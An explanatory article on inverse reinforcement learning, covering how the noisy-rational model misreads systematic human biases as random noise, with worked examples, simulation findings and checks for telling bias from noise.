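# When inverse reinforcement learning mistakes systematic human biases for random noise

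## How goals are inferred from behaviour, and what it means to treat errors as noise

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what a person wants from what they do. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which assigns a number to how much each situation or action is worth, and looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL starts with recorded behaviour and looks for a reward function that would account for it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), repeat his definition, which is to find the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time and of its sensory inputs, and a model of its surroundings.

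Engineers use IRL when they cannot write down the reward. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application. Researchers fitted 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Other researchers want only to understand the behaviour, such as what doctors aim for when they choose treatments. In both cases, an algorithm, called the learner, infers the reward from the recorded behaviour of a person, called the demonstrator. Demonstrators make errors, and most methods assume that those errors are random.

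### A decision problem in miniature

A person walks to work each morning, either through the park or along the main road. The park route takes ten minutes if the far gate is open. On a quarter of mornings the gate is locked, and the walker has to turn back and go round, which adds another fifty minutes. The main road always takes thirty minutes.

The states are the places the walker can be: home, the locked gate and the office. The actions available at home are "park" and "road". The dynamics are the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to the next, so "park" leads to the office with probability 0.75 and to the locked gate with probability 0.25. If the walker cares only about time, the rewards in units of ten minutes are −1 for the park, −3 for the road and −5 for the detour. A discount factor, γ, shrinks later rewards. Here it is 0.8 per step, which is steep but keeps the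 arithmetic simple. Together, the states, actions, dynamics, rewards and discount factor form a Markov decision process. A policy is the rule, possibly random, that the walker uses to pick an action in each state.

The long-run value of an action, written Q, is its immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of what follows. For the park that is −1 + 0.8 × 0.25 × (−5) = −2, and for the road it is −3. The park is better by 1, so a perfect planner would choose it every morning, including mornings when the gate turns out to be locked.

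### The noisy-rational model

The learner sees states and actions but never rewards. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), the first treatment of the problem in machine learning, assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal. That assumption is brittle because a single morning on the main road would rule out every reward function under which the park is better, however many mornings the walker had spent in the park. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) cites a long line of experiments in which people often chose differently when given the same options repeatedly.

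The usual repair is the noisy-rational model, also called the Boltzmann or softmax model. Better actions are exponentially more likely, but no action is impossible. Three equations define its most common form:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

V(s) = (1/β) · ln Σₐ exp(β · Q(s, a))

π(a | s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(β · Q(s, a′))

The first line gives the value of action a in state s, which is the immediate reward r plus the discounted average value of the states s′ that may come next. The second line gives the value of being in a state. It uses a smoothed maximum of the Q-values where an ordinary planner would use the largest one, which is why the first two lines together are called the "soft Bellman equation". The third line is the softmax rule, which turns values into choice probabilities.

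The rationality parameter β sets how strongly values influence choice. When β is zero, every action is equally likely, and as β grows towards infinity, choices get closer to optimal (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021, *Human irrationality*). With β = 1, the walker takes the park route on 73 per cent of mornings, since 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73. With β = 5, the walker does so on 99 per cent of mornings.

Inference then runs the model backwards. For any candidate reward function the learner solves the equations, reads off the probability of each recorded choice, and multiplies these together to get the likelihood of the whole record. Ramachandran and Amir combine the likelihood with a prior, the probability that each reward function had before any data came in:

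P(r | data) ∝ P(r) · Πᵢ π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

The result is a posterior, a probability for every candidate reward. They wanted this because a typical record leaves several quite different reward functions plausible. Their likelihood differs slightly from the equations above, in that it calculates future value as if the demonstrator will act perfectly from the next step on. The two versions agree for the walker, who has nothing left to decide after leaving home. Both can multiply the probabilities of separate choices only if the policy stays fixed over time and one morning's choice does not depend on the last.

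Developers use the same model in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where they train language models on people's comparisons between pairs of answers. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), the standard practice is to fix a single β, which treats every departure from the reward as uniform noise.

### Mistakes, or reasons the observer cannot see

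The formula does not specify what the randomness represents. The obvious interpretation is that it represents mistakes, where the walker means to take the better route but sometimes takes the worse one. Ramachandran and Amir interpret it this way, and describe the parameter in the exponent as the degree of confidence in the demonstrator's ability to choose well.

Economists derived the same formula from a different assumption. Their dynamic discrete choice models, which Rawat and Rust trace to the 1980s, assume that people make no mistakes. On each occasion the worth of an action is Q(s, a) + ε(a), where ε(a) is a shock that the person can see and the observer cannot, such as rain on the way, a letter to post or a wish to pass the bakery. The person takes the action with the highest total, but this deliberate choice looks random to an observer who can't see the shocks. If the shocks are independent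 across actions and occasions, and follow a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve that statisticians use for the largest of many draws) with scale 1/β, then the probability of choosing each action follows the softmax rule exactly, and the value of a state is the smoothed maximum. In economics, β usually means the discount factor and σ is the scale of the noise, so the β used here is 1/σ.

The private-shock interpretation also explains why, in the second equation with β = 1, the value of standing at home is −1.69, higher than the −2 of the better route. A walker who can see the day's shocks takes whichever route is better that day, so having both to choose from is worth more than always taking the route that is better on average. IRL researchers get the same number by assuming that the person receives a bonus for randomness itself, measured as entropy. Rawat and Rust remark that it is not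 clear why anyone should want such a bonus.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the private-shock model and the entropy model are equivalent when the shocks average zero and the two models' scales match. A given reward function and discount factor then produce the same action values, policy and distribution of recorded behaviour in both models, so nobody can tell from a record of states and actions, however long, which model is correct.

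*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example in which the same decisions could be errors or responses to information missing from the data. Doctors always prescribe one treatment to patients with low blood pressure, who make up a quarter of the total, and another to everyone else. If the hospital's data omit blood pressure, standard IRL may find that the second treatment has the higher reward and that a quarter of the doctors are acting suboptimally. The data are equally consistent with every doctor being right. Benac and colleagues say that the choice between these explanations has to come from prior belief, depending on whether one trusts the record-keeping or the doctors. The choice matters because a system built to help would presumably correct the minority decision under the first explanation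 and leave it alone under the second.

### What separates a bias from noise

Both stories assume that a person is more likely to choose the better action than a worse one. The exponential function always rises, so for any β above zero the action with the higher Q gets the higher probability. With two options, the better one is chosen more than half the time, and noise can only push that share towards one half, never past it. Experimental economists rely on the same property. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of measuring a person's taste for risk, direct choice and stated valuation. Under its basic assumptions about noise, the two methods may give different percentages for the same person, but both must fall on the same side of 50%.

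A systematic bias is a departure from optimal choice that recurs in the same direction in the same circumstances. Short-sightedness, a false belief or loss aversion can each make someone more likely to choose the worse action than the better one. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) point out in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* that if a bias makes someone repeatedly miss the option they prefer, a learner that models the misses as random error may infer that they do not prefer it.

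Biases also persist from one choice to the next, unlike independent noise. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) describes a commuter who takes a longer route than necessary four days in a row. With a known, fixed reward, the noisy-rational model still predicts the shortest route for day five with high confidence, because it assumes that each choice is independent of the earlier ones. An IRL learner can revise the reward, and will tend to take the four days as evidence that the commuter likes the longer route.

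The distinction between bias and noise is somewhat less clear than this suggests, because it depends on the assumed distribution of the noise. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that without an assumption about that distribution, choices reveal nothing about preferences, and that someone who chooses x over y more than half the time need not prefer x. Suppose x is better by 1 on 70 per cent of occasions and worse by 3 on the rest. A person who chooses perfectly each time picks x 70 per cent of the time, though y is worth 0.2 more on average. The noisy-rational model excludes such cases by assumption, since the difference between two of its shocks is distributed symmetrically around zero.

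A large enough bias can make the walker choose the worse route more often. The park is truly worth 1 more than the road, and with β = 1 the model predicts that the walker takes it on 73 per cent of mornings. Now suppose the walker remembers one bad winter and believes that the park gate is locked on about 71 mornings in 100, when the true figure is 25. The walker's goals and the amount of noise are unchanged, but the park now seems worth −3.85 against −3 for the road, so the walker takes it on only 30 per cent of mornings.

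A learner that knows the true frequency of the locked gate, and assumes that the walker knows it too, has to explain the 30 per cent through the reward. Inverting the softmax rule gives a difference in value of ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.85. The true difference is +1, so the inferred sign is wrong. If the learner takes the costs of the road and the detour as given, it can reach −0.85 only by setting the reward for the park at −2.85 instead of −1, which makes ten minutes in the park as unpleasant as 28 minutes of ordinary walking. A route planner using that reward would send the walker down the main road every morning.

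Getting β wrong has a milder effect. Choice probabilities depend only on the product of β and the reward, so, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a demonstrator with a different noise level from the one assumed looks just like a demonstrator with a rescaled reward. If a learner assumed β = 2 for an unbiased walker with β = 1, it would see the walker choose the higher-reward option 73 per cent of the time and infer a reward difference of 0.5, which is half the true size but preserves the ranking.

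Adjusting β cannot undo the bias either. If the learner already knew that A was better by 1 and fitted only β, it would need β = −0.85 to match the 30 per cent, but the model does not allow negative values. The nearest permitted value is zero, which treats the walker as choosing at random. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) describes simulated people who choose noisily according to a distorted sense of value and do not fit the noisy-rational model for any positive β. Fitting β to their behaviour has some use, but it cannot always reproduce that behaviour.

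More data makes the mistake worse in one respect, because the fitted difference stays at −0.85 while its uncertainty shrinks. Its standard error is 1/√(n × 0.3 × 0.7), where n is the number of mornings on record, so it falls from 0.22 with 100 mornings to 0.02 with 10,000.

| Mornings observed | Fitted value of A minus B | Standard error | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.85 | 0.22 | +1 |
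| 10,000 | −0.85 | 0.02 | +1 |

The posterior behaves the same way. Suppose a learner starts with just two equally likely candidates, "A is better by 1" and "B is better by 1". Each morning in the park multiplies the odds of the first against the second by e, and each morning on the road divides them by e. After 30 mornings in the park and 70 on the road, the odds favour the second candidate, which is false, by e⁴⁰ to one, or about 200 million billion to one.

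*Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves that when the truth lies outside the model, the posterior concentrates around the member of the model closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how poorly one probability distribution approximates another. Brunel (2026), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, extends the companion result, that the posterior becomes bell-shaped as data accumulate, to misspecified models whose log-likelihood is concave, as it is for a two-way softmax choice. In the walker's case, the closest member has a difference of −0.85, which reproduces the 30 per cent exactly, so no number of further mornings under the same conditions would expose the mistake. Evans and colleagues give a less contrived example, someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict that behaviour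 well and still fail to identify what the smoker values.

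## Estimating the damage when a bias is fitted as noise

The walker's mistaken belief about the gate is a single case, with numbers that suit the argument. To measure the damage more generally, an experimenter has to know the true reward and vary the person's bias and the learner's assumption separately. Chan and colleagues did this in 2021, in an early systematic test. They simulated the demonstrators because experimenters can't choose a real person's bias, and nobody knows a real person's true reward function well enough to check the learner's answers against it. Asking people what they value doesn't solve the second problem, because biases may distort what they report.

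### Biases as changes to the Bellman update

An unbiased planner can work out the value of every state by repeating one calculation, the Bellman update, until the values settle:

V(s) ← maxₐ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′)]

This is the soft Bellman equation with an ordinary maximum instead of the smoothed one. Chan and colleagues built eight kinds of imperfect planner by changing one part of this formula at a time.

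| Part changed | Bias | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | Random error (the noisy-rational model) | An average over actions, weighted by exp(β · value) |
| Transition probabilities | Illusion of control | p becomes pⁿ, rescaled to sum to one |
| Transition probabilities | Optimism or pessimism | p is multiplied by exp(ω · [r + γV]) and rescaled |
| Reward values | Prospect-theory bias | Gains and losses shrink logarithmically, and losses count c times as much |
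| Sum over time | Extremal bias | The larger of r and (1 − α)r + αV replaces the sum |
| Discount | Short-sighted discounting | A smaller γ |
| Discount | Short planning horizon | Only h rounds of the update |
| Discount | Hyperbolic discounting | (r + V) / (1 + kV) replaces r + γV |

The extra number in each formula sets the strength of the bias. With the illusion of control, for example, a large n makes the person act as if the most likely outcome were certain, while an n near zero makes every possible outcome seem equally likely. The extremal planner gives more weight to the most intense moment of an experience than to its total reward.

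In the walker example, a pessimist with ω = −0.5 turns a 25 per cent chance of a locked gate into 71 per cent, which is the belief that reversed the inferred preference. An illusion of control with n = 2 lowers the same chance to 10 per cent. A walker with a horizon of one step ignores the gate and compares only −1 for the park with −3 for the road, so the park seems better by 2 when it is really better by 1. A noisy-rational learner that knew the other costs would infer a reward of 0 for the park instead of −1. The inferred reward is wrong even though this walker chooses the better route more often than an unbiased one with the same noise.

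### When inference does worse than no inference

Chan and colleagues generated 20 random decision problems, each with 10 states and 2 actions. Each action led to one of two next states, with random probabilities. Three of the states paid a reward, each with four possible values, giving 4³ = 64 possible reward functions. The learner saw 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour and calculated the exact posterior over all 64, so errors from a crude algorithm could not be confused with the effect of the bias. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) had run into this problem. Learning the demonstrator's planning method from data could beat assuming the wrong one, but it required an approximate planner, and the resulting loss was far larger than the gain from learning.

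The score was log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the learner gives to the true reward. Lower is better. A learner that is certain of the true reward scores 0, and one that spreads its probability evenly over 64 candidates scores ln 64, or 4.16. Log loss has no upper limit, so a confident error scores far worse than ignorance. In the walker's case, with two equally likely candidates, log loss starts at 0.69. After the 30 mornings in the park and 70 on the road, it reaches 40.

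The learner first used the correct model of each demonstrator, including the strength of the bias, and then treated every demonstrator as noisy-rational with β = 10. Switching to the noisy-rational model did much more harm than the differences between biases, and it could leave the learner worse off than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. The switch also did serious harm in a driving simulation.

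In one small example, a person moves across a 5 × 5 sheet of ice and slips sideways on a fifth of moves. Falling into a hole gives a reward of −10. Two cells, one towards the top and one towards the bottom, give rewards between 0 and 4. From the starting point, someone who plans four steps ahead or fewer sees only the bottom reward, and goes there whatever the top one is worth. A noisy-rational person would go there only if the bottom reward were not much smaller than the top one, so the learner infers that it isn't. If the bottom cell is really worth 1 and the top cell 4, the learner gives the true values almost no probability.

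Some of the damage may come from setting β at 10, which assumes that people are very reliable. When a person picks an option worse by 1, the noisy-rational model gives that choice a probability of at most e^(−β) under the true reward. That is 0.37 with β = 1 and 0.00005 with β = 10, so a single biased choice can nearly rule out the true reward.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* comes closest to a replication. For three of the same biases, it compares a learner that assumes β = 1, one that fits β to practice runs with a known reward, and one that has the correct bias model. Fitting β reduced regret (the true reward lost by acting on the inferred one) for short-sighted and extremal demonstrators but made no difference for optimistic ones, and it often left regret well above what the correct model achieved. For very short-sighted demonstrators (γ = 0.1), the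 noisy-rational model fitted the behaviour closely but still did worse than the correct model, because it fitted about equally well whichever reward the learner tried.

Other experiments find less damage, partly because they measure it differently. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulated people who were still learning their way around a similar icy grid. With 25 possible rewards, the prior gave the true one a probability of 4 per cent. After 181 attempts, a learner that assumed a fixed noisy-rational policy gave it an average probability only slightly higher than that. This measure penalises confident errors less than log loss does, since they can lower the average by no more than 4 percentage points.

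Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) gradually increased the strength of the bias in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. In their grids, a person could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 or continue past lava to a goal worth more, and 30 per cent of moves did not go as intended. People who underestimated how often this happened headed for the goal too often, and short-sighted people stopped at the waypoint. The error in the inferred value of the goal grew with the gap between the person's behaviour and the noisy-rational prediction. Small gaps gave small errors, although Hong and colleagues also prove that exceptions exist.

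In language-model training, *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* sets β separately for each comparison. A second language model estimates how likely it is that a cognitive bias influenced the choice, and β falls towards zero as that estimate rises. The researchers built training data in which the biased answer won three times out of four. Models trained with the variable β were significantly less likely to prefer biased answers than models trained in the usual way. The method gives little weight to choices that look biased, which is sensible if those choices contain no useful information.

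### What a known bias can reveal

Chan and colleagues found that, when the learner had the correct model, every type of bias except the prospect-theory one had at least one strength at which the learner inferred the reward better than it could from a perfectly rational person. The advantage was largest with 30 steps of behaviour. Optimism with ω = 3.16 gave the best results, followed by the illusion of control with n = 0.1 and random error with β = 10. The pattern was similar on the icy grid.

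The statistical comparison used the best strength of each bias, and many other strengths made inference worse, especially the extreme ones. The label "illusion of control" is misleading at n = 0.1, where the person thinks they have much less control than they do. At that value, the walker would expect a locked gate on 47 per cent of mornings.

This happens because a perfect choice shows which option is best but little about how much better it is. A rational person on the ice takes the long way round a hole to a reward worth 4, whether the other cell is worth 1 or nothing. Someone who plans five steps ahead goes to the other cell only if it is worth 1, so an observer can tell the two cases apart. Similarly, in some positions a rational person backs away from a hole whichever cell has the larger reward, while an optimist takes the risk and heads for the better cell.

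Mutual information puts a number on this. If θ stands for the reward and π for the policy that the person follows under it, then

I(θ; π) = H(θ) − H(θ | π)

where H(θ) is the learner's uncertainty about the reward at the start and H(θ | π) is what remains once it knows the policy. With 64 equally likely rewards, H(θ) is 4.16. If the person would behave identically under all 64, the mutual information is zero and no algorithm can learn anything. If each reward leads to a different policy, it is 4.16 and the behaviour identifies the reward completely.

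Chan and colleagues prove that a rational person can be at the bottom of this range while an irrational one is at the top. Their first proof uses an artificial planner that assigns a different policy to each reward, so the policy identifies the reward. Their second uses the noisy-rational model and a choice between two actions, one with a reward of θ, a positive whole number, and the other with a reward of zero. A rational person always takes the first action, whatever θ is. A noisy-rational person takes it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βθ)), which is different for every θ, so θ can be inferred from the exact probability.

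The second proof generously assumes that the learner knows β and the exact policy. Without β, the learner can't tell whether the reward is large or the person chooses reliably. The policy may take a very long record of choices to estimate. For example, with β = 1, the person makes a mistake about once in 8,100 choices if θ is 9 and once in 22,000 if θ is 10.

The driving simulation tested the idea in a more realistic setting. A driver wants to move into the right-hand lane, where two cars are travelling more slowly, without losing speed. The driver repeatedly plans a few steps ahead, takes the first step and plans again. The four possible rewards differed only in how much the driver cared about speed. With four options, a uniform guess has a log loss of ln 4, or 1.386. Chan and colleagues also ran a common approximate method that returns a single best estimate of the reward. They checked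 how closely the estimated weights matched the true ones and how well a car using the estimated weights would drive.

| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Match with true weights (1 = perfect) | Driving result (1 = best, 0 = going straight on) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between the two cars under all four rewards, so watching them gave almost no information about which reward they had. Drivers with shorter horizons merged if they cared little about speed, and otherwise overtook by going off the road. The scores are consistent with a learner that could tell only whether a driver had merged or overtaken. If two of the four rewards lead to overtaking, that learner's expected log loss is ln 2, or 0.693. If only one does, it is ¾ · ln 3, or 0.824.

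The test favoured the learner, which was told exactly how far ahead the driver planned. The approximate method also started its search from the true weights. Its driving was best at five steps, but its weights were closest to the true ones at three, so a closer estimate of the reward did not always produce better driving. Chan and colleagues suggest that people might be trained to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, which in this simulation would mean teaching them to drive off the road.

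Later theory supports the underlying point without relying on particular biases. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who improve until their average shortfall from the best behaviour disappears. Their behaviour generally shows only which action they prefer in each state, and inferring more requires evidence of how they rank the other actions. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* excludes perfectly consistent demonstrators for a related reason, since its method needs some randomness in people's choices to identify the reward.

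*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example of what an imperfect demonstrator adds. An expert who chooses A over B shows that A is worth at least as much as B. If a second person chooses B, and the learner knows that this person's choices are never more than 0.2 worse than the expert's, then A is worth at most 0.2 more than B. The second person adds nothing if they behave as the expert does, or if the learner doesn't know that limit.

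*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) extends this to groups with no expert. With enough variety among the demonstrators, the limits alone can narrow the possible rewards to those that make the best behaviour optimal. Kim and colleagues also construct datasets on which their method gets arbitrarily close to the right answer, while a noisy-rational learner keeps a fixed error, even with a separate β for each person.

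A robotics experiment shows the difference between bias and noise more directly. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on simulated robot-arm movements paired with the true rewards. Some arms moved randomly, and others consistently reached for the wrong place, which in the extreme case was a mirror image of the target. The network coped with a lot of randomness, but it did substantially better when the errors were consistent enough to reverse. With enough examples, a learner can reflect a mirrored movement back to its target, but it can't undo a random one.

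### How accurate the bias model has to be

These benefits would matter little if the learner needed a perfect model of the person, so Chan and colleagues gave it the right type of bias with the wrong strength. In many cases it still inferred the reward much better than with the noisy-rational model. They also gave it the wrong type of short-sightedness, where it assumed a low discount factor when the person had a short planning horizon, or the reverse. Both versions still beat the noisy-rational model.

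Giles and Chan found a similar result with people who were still learning the task. Once the algorithm allowed for this learning, it usually did well even with the wrong details about how they learned. An approximate model may therefore avoid most of the damage. Chan and colleagues say that the algorithm still needs a precise model to do better with a biased person than with a rational one.

When data are scarce, a less accurate model can be the better choice. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that a learner often infers a better reward if it assumes a shorter horizon than the true one. A shorter horizon limits the range of policies the learner can fit, so the learner is less likely to overfit a small sample. Good results from a short-horizon model are therefore weak evidence that the person is short-sighted.

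### Tests with people

Chan and colleagues used only simulated demonstrators, each with one bias, and the learner's "correct" model was the same formula that had produced the behaviour. Real people have several biases at once, including some that nobody has described. Later researchers have run small tests in which they told people what to aim for, so they could compare the inferred reward with a known one.

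*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* includes a study of seven people who steered through a grid with deliberately slippery controls. Fitting β to each person's behaviour on other tasks gave better reward estimates than assuming β = 1. The study had no correct model of these people's biases, so it couldn't measure how much damage remained.

Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft down to a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off-centre. A learner that models them as near-perfect pilots infers the wrong position for the pad. The researchers then trained a policy to imitate the players. As they moved the learner's model of the players towards this policy in stages, its estimate of the pad's position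 improved. However, they trained the policy on recordings for which they already knew the pad's position, which a learner normally doesn't know.

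## Telling a systematic bias from random error in the data

Someone who chooses badly a third of the time may be careless or may have a consistent bias. An analyst can often tell which from the pattern of the errors, but not from their rate alone. Identifying the errors requires knowing the reward, so the checks below work best on tasks with a known goal, such as a practice run with an assigned target.

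### Checks on the pattern of errors

Random errors should not cluster in particular states without a reason. Suppose a person faces two equally easy situations 20 times each and makes 10 errors, all in the same situation. If errors fell at random over the 40 occasions, the chance of this would be

2 × C(20, 10) / C(40, 10) = 2 × 184,756 / 847,660,528 ≈ 0.0004

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k occasions out of n. A uniform rate of random error is therefore a poor explanation, unless the analyst went looking through many pairs of situations. Among 2,500 such pairs, one would look like this by chance.

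Errors can cluster even when the person has no false belief or odd goal. *Hierarchical Policy Learning via Spectral Decomposition* (2026) summarises research showing that when people steer robots remotely, their errors grow with the size and speed of the movement and drift smoothly over time. Such errors therefore cluster in fast movements and in runs.

The direction of the errors can also help distinguish bias from random error. If missing to the left is as bad as missing to the right, random misses should fall on both sides about equally often. The chance that ten such misses would split at least as unevenly as 9 to 1 is 0.02. Drift weakens this check too, because ten misses during one slow drift are closer to one observation than to ten.

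Repeated visits to the same state help to separate systematic bias from random error because, as *Suboptimal human inference can invert the bias-variance trade-off* explains, variability produces different answers to the same problem on different occasions. An analyst needs a separate record for each person, since an error rate of 30 per cent in pooled data could mean that everyone errs 30 per cent of the time or that three people in ten always err. If everyone erred at random 30 per cent of the time, the probability that a given person would err on 20 visits out of 20 would be 0.3²⁰, or about 1 in 29 billion.

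Higher stakes should reduce random errors. In the noisy-rational model with β = 1, a person picks the worse of two options 27 per cent of the time when the gap in value is 1, and 12 per cent when it is 2. A bias can instead make errors more frequent as the stakes rise. The walker who overestimates how often the park gate is locked sees the park as worse by 0.85 and takes the slower main road on 70 per cent of mornings. If every journey took twice as long, the imagined gap would double to 1.7 and the walker would take the main road on 85 per cent of mornings. A walker who disliked the park would react in much the same way, so this check can distinguish a bias from noise but can't distinguish it from a real preference.

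Changing the environment can separate bias from preference. Suppose the city removes the gate and the walker sees that it is gone. A learner that had attributed the walker's earlier choices to the reward, with values of −2.85 for the park and −3 for the road, would predict the park on 54 per cent of mornings. If those choices came from a false belief about the gate, the walker would now compare −1 for the park with −3 for the road and take the park on 88 per cent of mornings. Both explanations fitted the old record equally well, but a few dozen mornings without the gate would usually be enough to choose between them.

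### How the inferred reward can hide the pattern

The clustering check is hard to apply in most IRL problems because the learner does not know whether two situations are equally easy. That depends on the reward it is trying to infer. With β = 1, an error rate of one half in one situation implies that the two actions are worth the same, while an error rate of zero in another implies a large gap between them. A learner that can set the reward separately in each situation will infer that the person hardly cares what happens in the first and cares a great deal in the second.

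That answer fits the data very well by the usual measure. The record is about 5,600 times as likely under it as under the best explanation with the same gap in both situations, which has to predict errors on a quarter of all occasions. It also leaves no unexplained pattern that would alert the analyst to a problem. A system that acted on this reward would neglect the first situation, where the person most needs help.

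*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (2018) traces the difficulty to the softmax formula, in which a larger reward implies more consistent choices. The formula has no reference level for how uncertain a person should be in different situations.

Letting β vary by state does not solve this by itself. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) replaces the single β with a function β(s), so a person can be more reliable in some states than others. But choices still depend only on the product of β(s) and the reward, so with one person the learner cannot tell indifference from unreliability. Lerner proposes using several people who share a reward but are unreliable in different states. The work is preliminary, and Lerner did not run most of the planned experiments.

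*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) also assumes that people share a reward. Its model gives each person their own error in estimating that reward, separate from the randomness of their choices. Comparing people this way can expose an individual's bias, but an error that everyone makes will still look like part of the reward.

### Putting the randomness on whole policies

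Laidlaw and Dragan change where the randomness enters. Instead of making a fresh draw at every step, the person in their Boltzmann policy distribution draws a whole policy once and then follows it:

p(π) ∝ μ(π) · exp(β · J(π))

Here J(π) is the total discounted reward the person can expect from following policy π, and μ(π) is the weight of that policy before accounting for reward. Better policies are exponentially more likely, but someone who draws a poor one will keep making the same errors.

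In most of their experiments, Laidlaw and Dragan chose a μ that favours policies that nearly always take the same action in the same state. For a commuter with three routes, their setting is equivalent to crediting each route with 0.2 of a trip before any trips are observed. If the commuter takes the same route for four days, the chance of taking it again on the fifth is 4.2/4.6, or 91 per cent, before any adjustment for the route's length.

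For reward inference, this could limit the false confidence that builds up with repeated choices. After the walker's 30 mornings in the park and 70 on the road, the odds under the noisy-rational model are e⁴⁰ to one in favour of the false candidate, "the road is better by 1". Suppose instead that the walker drew a single policy, with β = 1, J equal to the value of one morning and a μ that treats the two routes alike. With the worse route worth zero, a policy of taking the park 30 per cent of the time is worth 0.3 if the park is better by 1 and 0.7 if the road is. As mornings accumulate, the odds in favour of the false candidate level off near e^0.4, or about 1.5 to one.

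Laidlaw and Dragan gave their model the reward and tested how well it predicted behaviour, so they did not test reward inference. Because nobody can list every possible policy, they trained a neural network to turn random numbers into policies that performed well and differed from one another. They then predicted a person's next action from the policies that best matched their earlier actions.

The first test of the policy distribution used simulated people who carried apples around an obstacle. Each person had a usual route and took it between 50 and 100 per cent of the time. The policy distribution predicted their behaviour better than the noisy-rational model did, especially for the most consistent people.

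The second test used recordings of real people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchen layouts, the noisy-rational model predicted the next action no better than chance. The policy distribution used data only from the current game, which lasted about three minutes, but did nearly as well as an imitation model trained on other people's games.

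The noisy-rational model failed less badly than it seems, because most of the recorded actions were "stay", where the player did nothing. A version of the policy distribution with no information about the reward also scored well, largely by predicting "stay". When Laidlaw and Dragan left out those actions, that version did poorly and the noisy-rational model improved, but the full policy distribution still beat both. The policy distribution can detect that an error is consistent without identifying its cause.

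### When the person saw something the record lacks

Errors that follow a pattern may also be responses to something missing from the record, as when a hospital's data omit blood pressure. The private shocks in the economic models that Rawat and Rust survey are independent, but a patient's unrecorded condition can last for a whole hospital stay, so the resulting "errors" can be as regular as those caused by a bias.

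Benac and colleagues estimate how much missing information it would take to make the decisions look near-optimal. They fit an ordinary reward function to all the cases, then freeze it and add adjustments for each case, with a penalty that keeps the adjustments few and small. In a simulated navigation task, the demonstrator received a hidden instruction to turn left or right at a central square. Ordinary IRL predicted 99.9 per cent of actions elsewhere but 68 per cent inside the square, and the adjustments were concentrated there. A task with two independent hidden instructions needed adjustments more than twice as large.

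Benac and colleagues also studied 1,684 intensive-care stays of patients with low blood pressure. Each hour, the doctors could give fluids, a drug that raises blood pressure, both or neither. Benac and colleagues hid some of the recorded measurements from the learner and compared the results.

| Information available to the learner | Match with doctors' actions, ordinary IRL | Match after adjustments | Average size of adjustments |
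|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 55% | 90% | 13.7 |
| Time and weakly predictive measurements | 55% | 91% | 13.6 |
| All recorded measurements | 63% | 89% | 5.6 |

The better match is weak evidence of missing information, since the method fits the adjustments to the same decisions that it then tries to match. The last column is more persuasive, because useful measurements cut the necessary adjustments by more than half, while weakly predictive ones made almost no difference. But the method assumes that the doctors are near-optimal, so if some doctors had a bias that others lacked, it would count the difference as missing information.

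The best way to tell a bias from a missing variable is to collect the suspected variable for a sample of cases. If blood pressure explains the unusual treatments, they should stop looking like errors once the learner has blood pressure data, whereas a bias would remain. An easier check is to see whether the unusual choices depend on the patient or the doctor. If patients reach doctors roughly at random and a quarter of them have low blood pressure, every doctor should choose the unusual treatment about a quarter of the time. If a quarter of the doctors choose it for every patient, a difference between the doctors is the more likely explanation.

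### When the person is still learning

People who are new to a task also make systematic errors, because they repeat a mistake until they discover a better option. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* shows what an observer can infer from these learners under two assumptions about how they improve.

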